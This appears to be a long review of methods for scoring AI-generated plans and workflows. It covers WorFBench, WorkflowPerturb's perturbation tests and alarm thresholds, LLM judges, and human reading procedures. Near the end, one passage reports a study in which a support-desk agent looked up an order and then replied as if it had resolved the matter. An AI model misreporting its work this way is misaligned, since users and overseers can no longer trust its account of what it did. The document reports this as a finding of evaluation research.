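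Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, on the references in WorFBench's 18,679 training examples. Its average graph score rose from 43.7 to 70.4, well above GPT-4's. On database queries, which were not in the training data, its score rose only from 39.7 to 48.7, below GPT-4's 54.4. The model probably learned useful facts about the training environments, but it may also have learned how finely tasks are divided in the references and where the arrows usually go. Either would raise its scores more on familiar tasks than on new ones.

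Checking whether the low-scoring workflows would do their tasks would show how much of the shortfall is real error. Qiao and colleagues report no such check, and *Chat2Workflow* (2026) similarly objects to benchmarks that assess workflows without running them.

### Sorting the low-scoring workflows

Qiao and colleagues did read the GPT-4 workflows with a graph score below 0.5, and sorted their faults into four types:

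- Granularity: the steps are not of the smallest executable size.
- Explicitness: the description of a step is too vague.
- Graph: the steps are right but the arrows are wrong.
- Format: the output doesn't follow the required format.

The WorFBench paper attributes most of the faults to a lack of knowledge about the environment. None of its four error categories is for workflows that differ from the reference but would work, so any such workflow had to be counted as one of the four errors.

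One of their two published examples, both from o1-preview, may be such a case. The task was to analyse an access log for malicious activity, "afterwards" retrieve a library's network policy, and "finally" get the publicity figures for a marketing campaign. The reference treats the three jobs as independent. The model listed the same three steps but put the log analysis before the other two. Qiao and colleagues call this a graph error, and the workflow has a chain F1 of 1 and a graph F1 of 0.67. It would still do all three jobs, and the word "afterwards" in the request partly supports its order.

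The extra arrows could make tasks take longer, though, by preventing independent steps from running in parallel. Qiao and colleagues timed each step in sets of function-calling tasks and calculated that running independent steps in parallel would reduce the average time by 18% to 35%, depending on the set.

The other example is a real mistake. The task was to put a cool potato in the garbage can of a simulated kitchen. In the reference, the agent finds the potato, takes it to the fridge, cools it and throws it away. In the model's plan, the agent goes straight to the fridge, takes out a cool potato and throws it away. This plan fails unless a potato is already in the fridge.

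Qiao and colleagues classify this as a granularity error, but smaller steps would not fix it, because the model wrongly assumed where the potato is. The scores also understate the error. If "take cool potato from fridge" matches the reference's "cool potato with fridge" and the other three steps match their obvious counterparts, the plan gets 0.80 on both scores. That graph score is higher than the log-analysis workflow or the merged e-mail checks would get, though both of those would work.

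### Giving the workflows to other models

Qiao and colleagues also tested whether workflows help a model carry out tasks. The fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B wrote a workflow for each task, and a second model received it as guidance. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator that includes the potato task, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Model and environment | Without workflow | With workflow |
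|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ALFWorld, seen | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4, ALFWorld, unseen | 28.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen-2-72B, ALFWorld, seen | 53.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen-2-72B, ALFWorld, unseen | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4, WebShop | 55.6 | 56.5 |

ALFWorld's "seen" tasks are set in rooms that occur in its training data, and its "unseen" tasks are set in new rooms. GPT-4 also took about 1.5 fewer actions per ALFWorld task with a workflow than without one.

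This is good evidence that the workflows contained something useful, but weaker evidence for the scoring, because Qiao and colleagues didn't test whether workflows with higher F1 scores helped more. The fine-tuned model was trained on successful attempts at ALFWorld tasks, and tasks of the same type have similar workflows. It could therefore pass on a recipe such as "find the object, take it to the fridge, cool it", which o1-preview lacked in the potato task. A single handwritten recipe for each type of task might have helped GPT-4 as much.

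The results on WebShop support this reading. Its tasks vary less and require less knowledge of the environment, and the workflows raised GPT-4's score there by less than one point.

### Later use of the scores

Other researchers have used the benchmark or its scores. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) uses WorFBench to test whether models can still plan after compression, which makes them smaller and cheaper to run.

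*ComfyUI-R1* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the chain and graph scores to ComfyUI, a program in which users create images by connecting ready-made components. Each step is a named component, so it is much easier to tell whether two steps are the same. The paper's fine-tuned model scored 0.62 on the chain and 0.51 on the graph, compared with 0.50 and 0.30 for GPT-4o with a few examples. ComfyAgent, a multi-agent system that also uses GPT-4o, scored 0.21 and 0.10.

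They also report how often workflows ran successfully on a different set of tasks. The fine-tuned model was again the best, at 67%, but this time ComfyAgent (56%) did better than GPT-4o with a few examples (23%).

The two tests differ in more than the scoring. Only the first supplied a list of candidate components, so the second may have favoured a system built to find its own. Fewer than half of ComfyAgent's workflows in the first test were well formed, which would have lowered its F1 scores. The reversal is therefore only a hint that scoring by similarity to a reference can rank systems differently from scoring by execution, but it comes from a setting where matching the steps should be unusually easy.

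## WorkflowPerturb: how scores react when steps are removed, merged or reworded

A score that compares a plan with a reference is hard to act on unless someone knows what kind of fault usually produces it. Kanda and colleagues ran into this problem at Microsoft while running LLexus, a system that turns troubleshooting guides for cloud services into workflows that software can carry out. According to *LLexus* (2024), engineers rely on these guides during incidents, but they are often long, vary in quality and require knowledge that only the team has.

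In LLexus, a series of language model agents choose the tools, extract the steps from the guide, fill in the details and check the result. An engineer reviews the finished workflow, and the system then runs the approved version whenever it is needed.

LLexus sometimes has to rewrite a workflow, and the new version can differ a lot from the approved one. Rerunning the same request, switching models or revising the prompt can change the steps. Teams can't always postpone a change of model. For example, Microsoft's schedule gave 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for every base version of GPT-4o on its Azure cloud service. After each change, an engineer must decide whether the new workflow still does the same job or has lost something whose absence could cause an outage, but there are too many workflows to read them all.

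Automatic scores could do some of this sorting, but Kanda and colleagues found them badly calibrated. A drop from 0.90 to 0.84 might mean harmless rewording or the loss of an essential dependency, and nobody could tell which from the score alone. Their benchmark, WorkflowPerturb, degrades workflows by known amounts and records how each score changes.

### Three changes at three levels

Kanda and colleagues took 4,973 reference workflows with at least five steps from WorFBench's training data. For each one, they had GPT-4o write nine altered copies, which makes 44,757 in all. The copies imitate three faults that kept recurring during more than two years of running LLexus:

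- Removed steps: the copy leaves out some of the steps.
- Merged steps: the copy combines steps, so that "locate the mug in the kitchen" and "pick up the mug" become one.
- Reworded steps: the copy keeps every step but describes some of them differently. "Find the remote control" becomes "locate the remote control device".

Each change affects 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, rounded up to a whole number. The median workflow has six steps, so the three levels usually affect one, two and three steps. A "10%" deletion therefore removes about 17% of a six-step workflow and 20% of a five-step one.

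A program checked that each copy had the right number of changes. GPT-4o's first attempts failed this check for 18% of deletions, 28% of mergers and 45% of rewordings, but retries and stronger models fixed nearly all of them. Counting changes can't show whether a reworded step keeps its meaning, so Kanda and colleagues also read 90 of the copies and found that 89 were as intended. The other, a merged workflow, kept the instruction to print a shipping label but lost the step of sending the package.

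WorkflowPerturb then compared every copy with its original using seven scores: chain F1 and graph F1 from WorFBench, BLEU, GLEU, BERTScore, Kendall's tau, and a rating from 0 to 5 by a GPT-4o judge.

### Average reactions

Kanda and colleagues summarise each score's reaction as a sensitivity. If s10, s30 and s50 are the average scores at the three levels, the sensitivity is

½ × [(s10 − s30)/0.20 + (s30 − s50)/0.20] = 2.5 × (s10 − s50).

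For graph F1 and removed steps, the sensitivity is 2.5 × (0.90 − 0.61), or about 0.72. The benchmark's target score for removed and merged steps is the share of steps left unchanged, which gives a sensitivity of 1. For rewording, the target score is always 1, so the ideal sensitivity is 0.

The table gives the average scores at 10%, 30% and 50%, followed by the sensitivity in brackets. The judge's ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

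| Score | Steps removed | Steps merged | Steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 (0.72) | 0.86, 0.66, 0.45 (1.04) | 0.97, 0.91, 0.85 (0.29) |
| BLEU | 0.79, 0.52, 0.29 (1.23) | 0.87, 0.71, 0.51 (0.88) | 0.85, 0.66, 0.50 (0.88) |
| BERTScore | 0.81, 0.68, 0.72 (0.24) | 0.41, 0.36, 0.32 (0.23) | 0.94, 0.86, 0.79 (0.39) |
| Kendall's tau | 0.81, 0.61, 0.44 (0.94) | 0.74, 0.46, 0.17 (1.42) | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 (0.02) |
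| GPT-4o judge | 0.64, 0.36, 0.32 (0.80) | 0.65, 0.41, 0.37 (0.70) | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 (−0.03) |

Chain F1 is almost identical to graph F1 throughout, and GLEU behaves much like BLEU.

The structural scores fall almost in a straight line as steps are removed, mostly because of how they are calculated. If k of n steps remain and all of them match, chain F1 is 2k/(n + k). For a six-step workflow, removing one, two or three steps gives 0.91, 0.80 and 0.67, close to the published averages. This pattern confirms that the matching finds steps whose wording hasn't changed. Chain F1 can't be used to tell which step is missing, because losing any one of the six gives the same score.

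BLEU falls faster because it penalizes short texts. This penalty alone would lower the score of a text half the reference's length to 0.37. BLEU also falls steeply under rewording, so a low score could mean lost steps or just different words.

Kendall's tau, as the paper defines it, should stay at 1 when steps are deleted, because the remaining steps keep their order. The published averages are close to the share of steps that remain, which is 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 when a five-step workflow loses one, two and three steps. The code presumably lowers tau for missing steps, although the definition doesn't include this. If so, a team that used a standard version of tau would see no change in the score when a step is deleted.

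### Why BERTScore rises when more steps disappear

BERTScore has the lowest sensitivity to removed and merged steps. For removed steps, the score falls from 0.81 at 10% removal to 0.68 at 30%, a rate of 0.67, then rises to 0.72 at 50%, a rate of 0.20. The sensitivity of 0.24 does not reflect this reversal because the middle score cancels out of the formula.

The rise comes from how Kanda and colleagues pair the steps. They compare the first step of the copy with the first step of the original, the second with the second, and so on, until the shorter list runs out. Suppose a copy of a six-step workflow has lost steps 3 and 5. Its steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 are then compared with the original's 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only the first two pairs match. If matching pairs score 1 and other pairs 0.3, the average is 0.65. If the copy loses step 4 as well, its steps 1, 2 and 6 are compared with steps 1, 2 and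 3, and the average rises to 0.77 because there is one fewer mismatched pair.

At the 50% level, the comparison covered only three steps on average. Workflows with one or two steps left to compare scored 0.78 on average, while those with six or more scored 0.58.

The same rule probably explains much of BERTScore's low average for merged steps, since merging two early steps moves every later step up by one. Kanda and colleagues suggest that embeddings react to the more general wording of merged steps, but their results can't separate the two explanations.

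### The judge's plateau

The GPT-4o judge's average score falls from 0.64 to 0.36 as the share of deleted steps rises from 10% to 30%, then only to 0.32 at 50%. The score can therefore be used to tell that several steps are missing, but hardly to tell whether 30% or 50% of them are.

The rubric may explain some of this. A workflow gets 2 out of 5 if it "omits several key steps", which fits both two missing steps and three, and the next rating down is for one that "breaks core logic". A rubric based on the number of missing steps might have produced a steadier decline.

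The judge did react to the missing steps, which LLM judges don't always do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations and found them poor at noticing omissions. It explains that a judge asked an open question about gaps has no passage to examine, because the missing fact isn't in the note. Having the judge first list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note partly fixed this. Kanda and colleagues' prompt similarly tells the judge to list the steps of both workflows and match them.

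However, the judge rated workflows with merged steps almost as low as those with missing steps, at 0.65 against 0.64 for the mildest level, even though merging is supposed to keep every action. An engineer who saw only the rating couldn't tell whether a workflow had lost a step or combined two.

### Harmless rewording and the structural scores

Rewording is meant to leave every step and dependency in place, so graph F1 should stay at 1. It fell below 1 for 20% of the copies with the mildest rewording, 42% at the middle level and 59% at the highest. The lowest score was 0.27.

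Step matching causes most of these cases, because a faithful rewording can fall below the similarity threshold of 0.8. Kanda and colleagues did not try other thresholds, such as WorFBench's 0.6.

A reworded step that fails to match lowers chain F1 more than a missing step does. If a plan omits one of six steps, the remaining five all match and chain F1 is 10/11, or 0.91. If that step is instead reworded and fails to match, it counts as both a missing step and an extra one, and chain F1 is 10/12, or 0.83.

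### Alarm thresholds and their error rates

Kanda and colleagues recommend two scores for each kind of change, with an alarm threshold for the first. They set each threshold between that score's averages at the 10% and 30% levels, or close to the 30% average, to flag most moderate damage while letting most mild damage pass.

The last three columns of the table show how often each alarm goes off for individual workflows.

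| Alarm | Recommended for | Second score | 30% removed | 30% merged | 50% reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph or chain F1 below 0.75 | removed steps | judge | 58.4% | 77.9% | 21.5% |
| Kendall's tau below 0.65 | merged steps | graph or chain F1 | 70.5% | 89.7% | 1.7% |
| BLEU or GLEU below 0.70 | reworded steps | BERTScore | 92.2% | 40.5% | 91.8% |

The alarm for removed steps misses 41.6% of workflows missing 30% of their steps, and it goes off for 21.5% of workflows in which half the steps are reworded without changing their meaning. A threshold near an average score will always miss many cases, because many individual scores lie above the average. When half the steps are removed, all three alarms go off more than 99% of the time.

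Some misses also result from rounding, so whether the alarm goes off can depend on the workflow's length rather than on what is missing from it. A six-step workflow that loses 30% of its steps loses two, which gives a chain F1 of 0.80 and no alarm. A seven-step workflow loses three, which gives 0.73 and an alarm. A five-step workflow loses two, and its score is exactly at the threshold.

Raising the threshold to 0.85 would catch the six-step case, but it would also flag any six-step workflow with one unrecognised rewording, which scores 0.83.

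By these figures, Kendall's tau detects removed steps better than the recommended structural scores. It flags more of the 30% deletions and far fewer harmless rewordings. Its main drawback is that it flags slightly more of the mildest deletions (4.3% instead of 2.9%) and mergers (21.0% instead of 15.0%), which Kanda and colleagues intend to let through.

The BLEU alarm is harder to justify. It goes off for 91.8% of the most heavily reworded copies, but every reworded copy in the benchmark is harmless, so it is detecting new wording rather than damage. BERTScore, used alongside it, is supposed to show whether the meaning has changed, but the benchmark can't test that because it has no copies in which rewording changed the meaning, for example by replacing "withhold" with "administer".

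Kanda and colleagues suggest raising an alarm only when both scores in a pair cross their thresholds. This would reduce false alarms but also catch fewer real deletions, and they give no error rates for the pairs. To save money, they suggest running the cheaper scores first and using the judge, which costs up to a cent per call, only for ambiguous cases. The judge would then never see a damaged workflow that scores well above the threshold.

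### One hundred regenerated workflows

Suppose a team changes its model and regenerates 100 workflows. Ten of them have lost 30% of their steps. The other 90 are sound, but 30 have half their steps reworded and 60 have a tenth reworded. If the benchmark's rates apply, each alarm on its own would produce these results on average:

| Alarm | Damaged workflows caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 | Share of alarms that are real |
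|---|---|---|---|
| Graph or chain F1 below 0.75 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 44% |
| Kendall's tau below 0.65 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 90% |
| BLEU or GLEU below 0.70 | 9.2 | 30.1 | 23% |

With the structural alarm, an engineer would read about 13 workflows, fewer than half of them damaged. About 87 would pass, including four with missing steps. A pass lowers the chance that a workflow is damaged from 10% to about 5%, which is useful but may not be enough for a system that responds to outages.

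The team also doesn't know which kind of change has occurred, so it can't pick the matching alarm. If it runs all three and investigates whenever any of them goes off, it will get at least BLEU's 30 false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real depends as much on the mix of workflows as on the error rates. If only two of the 100 workflows had missing steps and the rest were reworded in the same proportions as before, about one structural alarm in eight would be real. Mohammadi (2026) did a similar calculation in *trajectory-judge* for a model that checked a simulated customer-support agent by reading only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The model caught 61% of faulty runs and flagged 33% of correct ones. If 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of its alarms would be real.

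The example also leaves out the sound workflows that are hardest to score. A new model might replace a troubleshooting method with a different one that works equally well, as plan B does for the database. WorkflowPerturb has no such alternatives, so its false alarm rates cover only workflows that use the reference's method.

### What the benchmark counts as damage

Kanda and colleagues count merging steps as damage because each step in LLexus should call one tool. That is a fair rule for software, but a person can follow "locate the mug in the kitchen and pick it up" as easily as two separate steps. A team that writes plans for people should therefore treat many of the alarms for merged steps as false.

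Severity in the benchmark is the share of steps altered, not the harm the change would cause. A ten-step version of plan A would get a chain F1 of 0.95 whether it lost its only check on the copied data or a step that sends a courtesy message. The target score is 0.9 in both cases, so a score could be perfectly calibrated by the benchmark's standard and still not distinguish a dangerous omission from a trivial one.

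WorkflowPerturb doesn't cover added or duplicated steps, changes of order, wrong dependencies or wrong tools. Plan C's only fault is a change of order, so the benchmark gives no evidence about how well the alarms would catch it.

The workflows also differ from those that prompted the study. 86% of them come from WikiHow or the household simulator ALFWorld, and only 13 have 20 steps or more. The judge's sensitivity to removed steps was about 0.8 for workflows of up to 15 steps but 0.32 for the 22 longer ones. With so few long workflows, the difference could be due to chance, and Kanda and colleagues regard long workflows as untested.

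GPT-4o wrote most of the altered copies and also judged them, which may have raised its near-perfect ratings for harmless rewording. WorkflowPerturb used no other judge, so the plateau in its ratings between 30% and 50% deletion may not occur with newer models.

Kanda and colleagues didn't run any of the workflows, because no shared test environment could handle such varied tasks and tools. The study therefore doesn't show how often a workflow with a graph F1 of 0.76 fails, or whether it fails more often than one with 0.90.

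### Why damage known plans

Despite these gaps, damaging plans in controlled ways is a good way to learn what a score means. Anyone who removes two steps from an approved plan knows, without asking raters, that the copy contains less than the original. The task stays the same, so a change in the score must come from the edit. Using several levels of damage also reveals more than the single level in Brienza and colleagues' noun-swapping test of PG2S. One level would not have shown BERTScore's rise or the judge's plateau.

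A bad result is more informative than a good one. A score that barely changes when half the steps are removed is unsuitable for detecting missing steps, but one that does change may still be responding to the wrong things, such as the number of steps.

Damage tests agree with human judgment more closely on some tasks than on others. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models damage reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They ranked evaluation scores by how closely each followed the level of damage, then compared this ranking with one based on human ratings. For questions about local knowledge in Czech and Slovak, the two rankings correlated at up to 0.96. For summaries of news articles, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model and prompt that produced the damage, and for most translation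 pairs it was between about 0.3 and 0.5. No one has yet made this comparison for plans, which are more like summaries than short factual answers because they can take many valid forms.

In radiology, *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scores for computer-written reports on CT scans by adding errors, rewording the reports and comparing the scores with clinicians' ratings. BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even when a report contained several factual errors, while GREEN, a score designed for radiology, fell by 0.61. Rewording should have little effect on a good score, and CRG, another specialised score, was among the least affected, so rewording tests alone would have made it look like one of the best choices. But on 175 reports that clinicians rated, chosen because the scores disagreed about them, CRG correlated negatively with the ratings, while GREEN had a correlation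 of 0.70.

Software testers have long planted faults in programs to see whether their tests catch them, and have argued about whether these faults resemble real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews earlier studies of the question. One found that planted and real faults produced quite similar errors, and another found that faults planted by hand could make a set of tests look worse than it was. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that no earlier work had systematically examined whether planted faults resemble real ones in deep learning systems.

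Mohammadi's results suggest that planted faults can differ greatly from the faults language model agents make on their own. A judge told to check every step caught 44 of 50 planted faults in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model ran the support desk, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs out of 60, all of them early stops, and the same judge caught only 6 of these. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the matter. None of the planted faults imitated this behavior.

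The three changes in WorkflowPerturb are based on faults seen in LLexus, but GPT-4o chose which steps to alter. Kanda and colleagues advise teams to repeat the procedure on their own approved workflows and set their own thresholds. A team with records of past failures could also recreate the omissions that caused them, and include in the test different workflows that engineers had approved for the same job.

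## Workflow steps and research plans read by people

A person who reads two plans can often tell a workable alternative from a mistake. Similarity scores can't do this reliably, so human reading can also show how often they are wrong. In *FLOWSTEP*, Huang, Lin and Kashiwa (2026) used human reading to check the grading of workflows for GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds, tests and releases software. Each workflow step either calls a reusable component, known as an Action, or runs a shell script.

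Five language models each wrote 1,000 scripts, given the earlier steps of the workflow and the name of the missing step if it had one. A script counted as correct only if it exactly matched the developer's. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 29.6%. Some mismatches were trivial. In one, the model wrote "pip install mythx-cli" where the developer had "pip3 install mythx-cli". Both commands install the same package, unless "pip" belongs to a different version of Python on that computer.

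Huang, Lin and Kashiwa drew 350 of the mismatched scripts at random, and two of them separately compared each script with the developer's. A script got 2 points if it did the same job, 1 if it needed a minor change, and 0 if it did something else or lacked an important function. The two readers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82, which means they disagreed 18% as much as random labelling would. They settled most differences by discussion and left 18 scripts to the third author.

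Under the standard formula, estimating a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes at most 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² cases, or about 384. The required sample is slightly smaller when the pool is limited, and here it falls to 350 because the five models produced nearly 4,000 mismatches in total. The 5-point margin applies only to the mismatches from all five models taken together. For a single model, with about 70 scripts in the sample, the margin is about 12 points.

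### How many "wrong" steps were right

In *Toward Automatically Completing GitHub Workflows*, Mastropaolo, Zampetti and colleagues (2023) counted how often exact matching misjudged an earlier system's suggestions. They read 384 suggested steps that did not match the developer's and sorted them into four groups.

| What the readers found | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The step would behave differently | 159 | 41% |
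| Right command or Action, wrong arguments | 98 | 26% |
| Needs a minor edit, about 11 characters on average | 108 | 28% |
| Only the step's name is wrong or missing | 19 | 5% |

Exact matching may have been right about some of the 59% outside the first group, because a command with the wrong arguments can fail completely, for example by running the tests in an empty folder. Only the 19 steps with a different name would certainly have done the same job unedited. Some of the 108 probably would have too, since one published example differs from the developer's step only in the version of an Action. The error rate of exact matching on these steps is therefore between 5% and 33%.

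Even the first group may contain good steps, because the readers were still comparing each suggestion with what the developer had done. *FLOWSTEP*'s three-point scale has the same limitation. *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (2022) has a separate category for outputs that differ in meaning from the reference but are still valuable. Three of its authors read 100 "wrong" outputs for each of three tasks. Of the 100 code revisions, 89 really were wrong, but 36 of the 100 reviewer's comments had the same meaning as the reference in different words. Exact matching is apparently much less reliable for ordinary language, which most task plans use, than for code.

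### LLM judges on the same scripts

Huang, Lin and Kashiwa then had the five models judge the 350 scripts on the same scale, with the developer's script as a reference. They tried each judge with and without a worked example and compared the results with the final human labels.

| Grader | Alpha, no example | Alpha, one example | Rank correlation, no example | Rank correlation, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
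| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.701 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.663 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.604 | 0.687 | 0.619 | 0.695 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.658 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.631 | 0.612 | 0.665 | 0.679 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.490 | 0.285 | 0.522 | 0.382 |
| ROUGE-L | – | – | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| BLEU-4 | – | – | 0.514 | 0.514 |

Only two of the ten judge configurations had a higher rank correlation than ROUGE-L, which counts shared words in order. This is a poor result for the judges, but it doesn't mean that word overlap is a good way to grade plans in general. Scripts are short, and changing one word in a command often changes what the command does. On the database plans, word overlap ranked the risky plan C above the sound plan B. ROUGE-L also produces only a score, so someone has to choose a pass mark before using it to accept or reject plans.

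The judges' grades differed from people's mostly on scripts that were almost correct. Both Claude models and GPT-4.1 tended to put correct scripts in this middle category, and GPT-3.5-turbo rarely graded any script as correct. Each judge also graded some scripts that it had written. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. A judge cost no more than $1.41 to grade all 350 scripts, which is cheap enough for a first pass, with people reading the borderline cases.

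### Research plans and what users want

Two readers who agree about what every step does may still prefer different plans. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied such preferences with a deep research agent, which answers a question by finding papers and writing a long report. Before writing, the agent proposed eight actions, such as "Add a section on datasets", and the user ticked the ones they wanted and gave reasons. The ticked actions form a rough, unordered plan for the report.

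Nineteen computer science researchers did a total of about 450 hours of paid work over five weeks. Each picked about 50 questions that real users had asked. For each one, a language model proposed four actions based on the question alone and four that also drew on papers the researcher had chosen to represent their interests. The researchers made 8,103 choices and ticked about 65% of the actions. After reading each report, they judged how well the agent had carried out the ticked actions.

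The readers rarely rejected an action for being wrong. Of the roughly 2,400 reasons for rejection that Balepur and colleagues sorted, only 75 were that the action contained an error or rested on a misunderstanding. The most common reason, with 394 cases, was that the action would narrow the report too much, and in another 257 cases it would have made the report too broad. One researcher rejected code examples because "this is a theoretical question". Someone building a system might want those examples, so no single reference plan could be right for both of them.

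To test how much preferences depend on the individual, Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5 predict whether a researcher would tick an action. They scored the predictions by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for ticked actions and the F1 for unticked ones. Random guessing scored 0.50. GPT-5 scored 0.60 when given past choices from all the researchers, and 0.68 when given the same number of past choices from the researcher whose ticks it was predicting.

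Even one person's choices can change over time, so they are not a fixed answer key. Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their old questions. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a macro-F1 of 0.672, hardly better than GPT-5's 0.664 on the same questions. Individual scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945, though four questions per person are too few to measure this precisely. One researcher had first wanted definitions in a report on fall detection because they suited the intended audience. Reading the report for themselves, the researcher no longer wanted definitions because they "already know what a fall is".

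The two sets of proposed actions sometimes overlapped, so Balepur and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for duplicates instead of setting a similarity threshold. If a researcher ticked a duplicated action, both sources got credit for it, and the system drew another action to bring the list back to eight.

In a follow-up study, the researchers ticked 85.7% of the actions GPT-4.1 proposed from their earlier choices and 81.7% of those it proposed from the question alone. Only 12.1% of the actions in the two sets overlapped, though the exact figure depends on what GPT-4.1 counted as a duplicate. If either set had been used as the reference, the other would have scored low, even though people accepted both at almost the same rate.

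### A procedure for reading plans

Qualitative inspection means reading plans side by side and recording which steps differ and what each difference would cause. An evaluator can do it as follows:

1. Draw the plans at random and hide which system wrote each one.
2. Align the steps of the two plans by what they do.
3. Mark each step as kept, reworded, merged, split, moved, added or missing.
4. Write down what each difference would cause.
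5. Build categories of differences from a first sample.
6. Have two readers apply the categories separately to new plans.
7. Report how far the readers agreed and which cases did not fit.

Hand-picked examples can illustrate a fault but can't show how common it is, and small random samples give only a rough estimate. With 20 plans, the margin of error on a share can be as wide as 22 percentage points, and if none of them has a certain fault, up to 14% of all the plans could still have it. The sample should also include plans with high automatic scores. Qiao and colleagues read only low-scoring workflows from WorFBench, and a reader who selected plans the same way using step counts would never see plan C.

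Hiding a plan's source matters because readers' expectations can affect how they judge it. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) suggests that people can trust a model more after it has refined its plan, even if its planning hasn't really improved, so readers should not know which plan is the revision. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared research ideas from people and from a language model, and their reviewers did not know where each idea came from. They also selected at random the examples they published in detail.

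### The database plans, step by step

Steps with different names can do the same job, so readers need to match them by purpose. In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), two authors separately read 382 workflows and labelled each step by its intent, whatever the developer had called it. In the database example, "check the copy" and "compare the servers" would both get the label "verify the data".

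Plans B and C both keep plan A's step "switch users over". Their other differences from plan A are as follows:

| Difference from plan A | Mark | What it would cause |
|---|---|---|
| B makes no backup | Missing | There is no separate copy, but the old server still has the data |
| B sets up replication instead of copying once | Missing and added | Changes made during the move also reach the new server |
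| B compares the servers instead of checking the copy | Reworded | Nothing, because this still happens before users switch |
| B keeps the old server | Added | Users can go back to it if the new server fails |
| C checks the copy after users switch | Moved | Users may be working on damaged data, and the backup lacks their latest changes |

Plan B has four differences from plan A and plan C has one, so counting the marks would make C look better. The last column shows that C is riskier. With this column, the reader also doesn't have to treat plan A as correct. If plan B avoided a fault in plan A, the reader would record that difference as an improvement.

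The example also shows two gaps in the list of marks. Replication replaces copying, but the reader has to record this as one missing step and one added step. A "replaced" mark would be clearer. Plan C swaps the check and the switch, so readers could record that the check moved later, that the switch moved earlier, or both. They need a rule for counting the swap as one difference.

Two experts might disagree about the missing backup. One might call it harmless because the old server remains available. The other might point out that if somebody accidentally deletes records during the move, replication will delete them from the new server too, but a backup would still have them. The most useful entry would be "harmless if the company already makes regular backups."

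### Faults that readers miss

The column of consequences is only as good as the reader's knowledge, and people tend to trust a plan that looks sensible. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people model-written plans for six everyday tasks, such as making a payment or booking a flight. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. The study counted trust as calibrated if it matched the quality of the plan. For the sound plans, 75% to 97% of people had calibrated trust, depending on the task and the group. For the flawed plans, only 3% to 27% did, because most people trusted those too.

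About half of the participants could edit the plans. On average, their edits made all three sound plans worse and improved only one of the flawed ones. That plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the agent left one transaction out. The task never succeeded with the original plan. When people could edit the plan, the task still succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time, because most of them didn't notice or didn't fix the problem. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

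These participants were not specialists, and they saw one plan at a time. Reading two plans side by side should make an omission easier to notice. Asking them to write down the effects of each merged step might also have led more of them to ask how the agent would carry it out. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, explanations from the model helped people judge plans more accurately but hardly changed how much they trusted the planner.

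Specialists also miss faults. Si and colleagues started with research proposals, 19 written by experts and 24 by a language model, that other experts had already reviewed. Then 43 researchers carried out one project each, spending 103 hours on average, and a new group of experts reviewed the results.

| Overall score out of 10 | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from people | 4.60 | 3.97 |
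| Ideas from the model | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas as proposals, but their scores fell significantly more after execution. They ended up below the human ideas, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which the earlier reviews had almost entirely overlooked. For most criteria, an idea's score before execution was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards.

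An inspection should therefore separate what the readers know from what only a trial could show. An administrator can tell from the text that plan C checks the copy too late. But only a trial could show whether replication in plan B will keep up with the database on a busy day, so the administrator should record this as untested.

### Categories that hold for new plans

After reading a first sample, readers can group the differences by their consequences. For database moves, the categories might be "safeguard missing", "safeguard too late", "different method, same result" and "harmless addition". Without the last two, readers would have to record every valid alternative as a fault, which is the problem with WorFBench's four categories. Using an existing error taxonomy, such as that of the Agent Planning Benchmark, saves work and prevents readers from tailoring the categories to their findings,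 but it may not suit the task.

Categories built from a sample will fit that sample, so they need to be tested on other plans. Huang, Lin and Kashiwa, for example, reread the 159 steps that Mastropaolo and colleagues had found to be really wrong, and noticed that in 53 of them the older system had written a script in place of an Action or the reverse. This finding suited them, because their own system decides between the two before writing anything. But they also found that such mix-ups made up 28.7% of the older system's errors on a separate, much larger set of steps, so the pattern wasn't peculiar to the sample.

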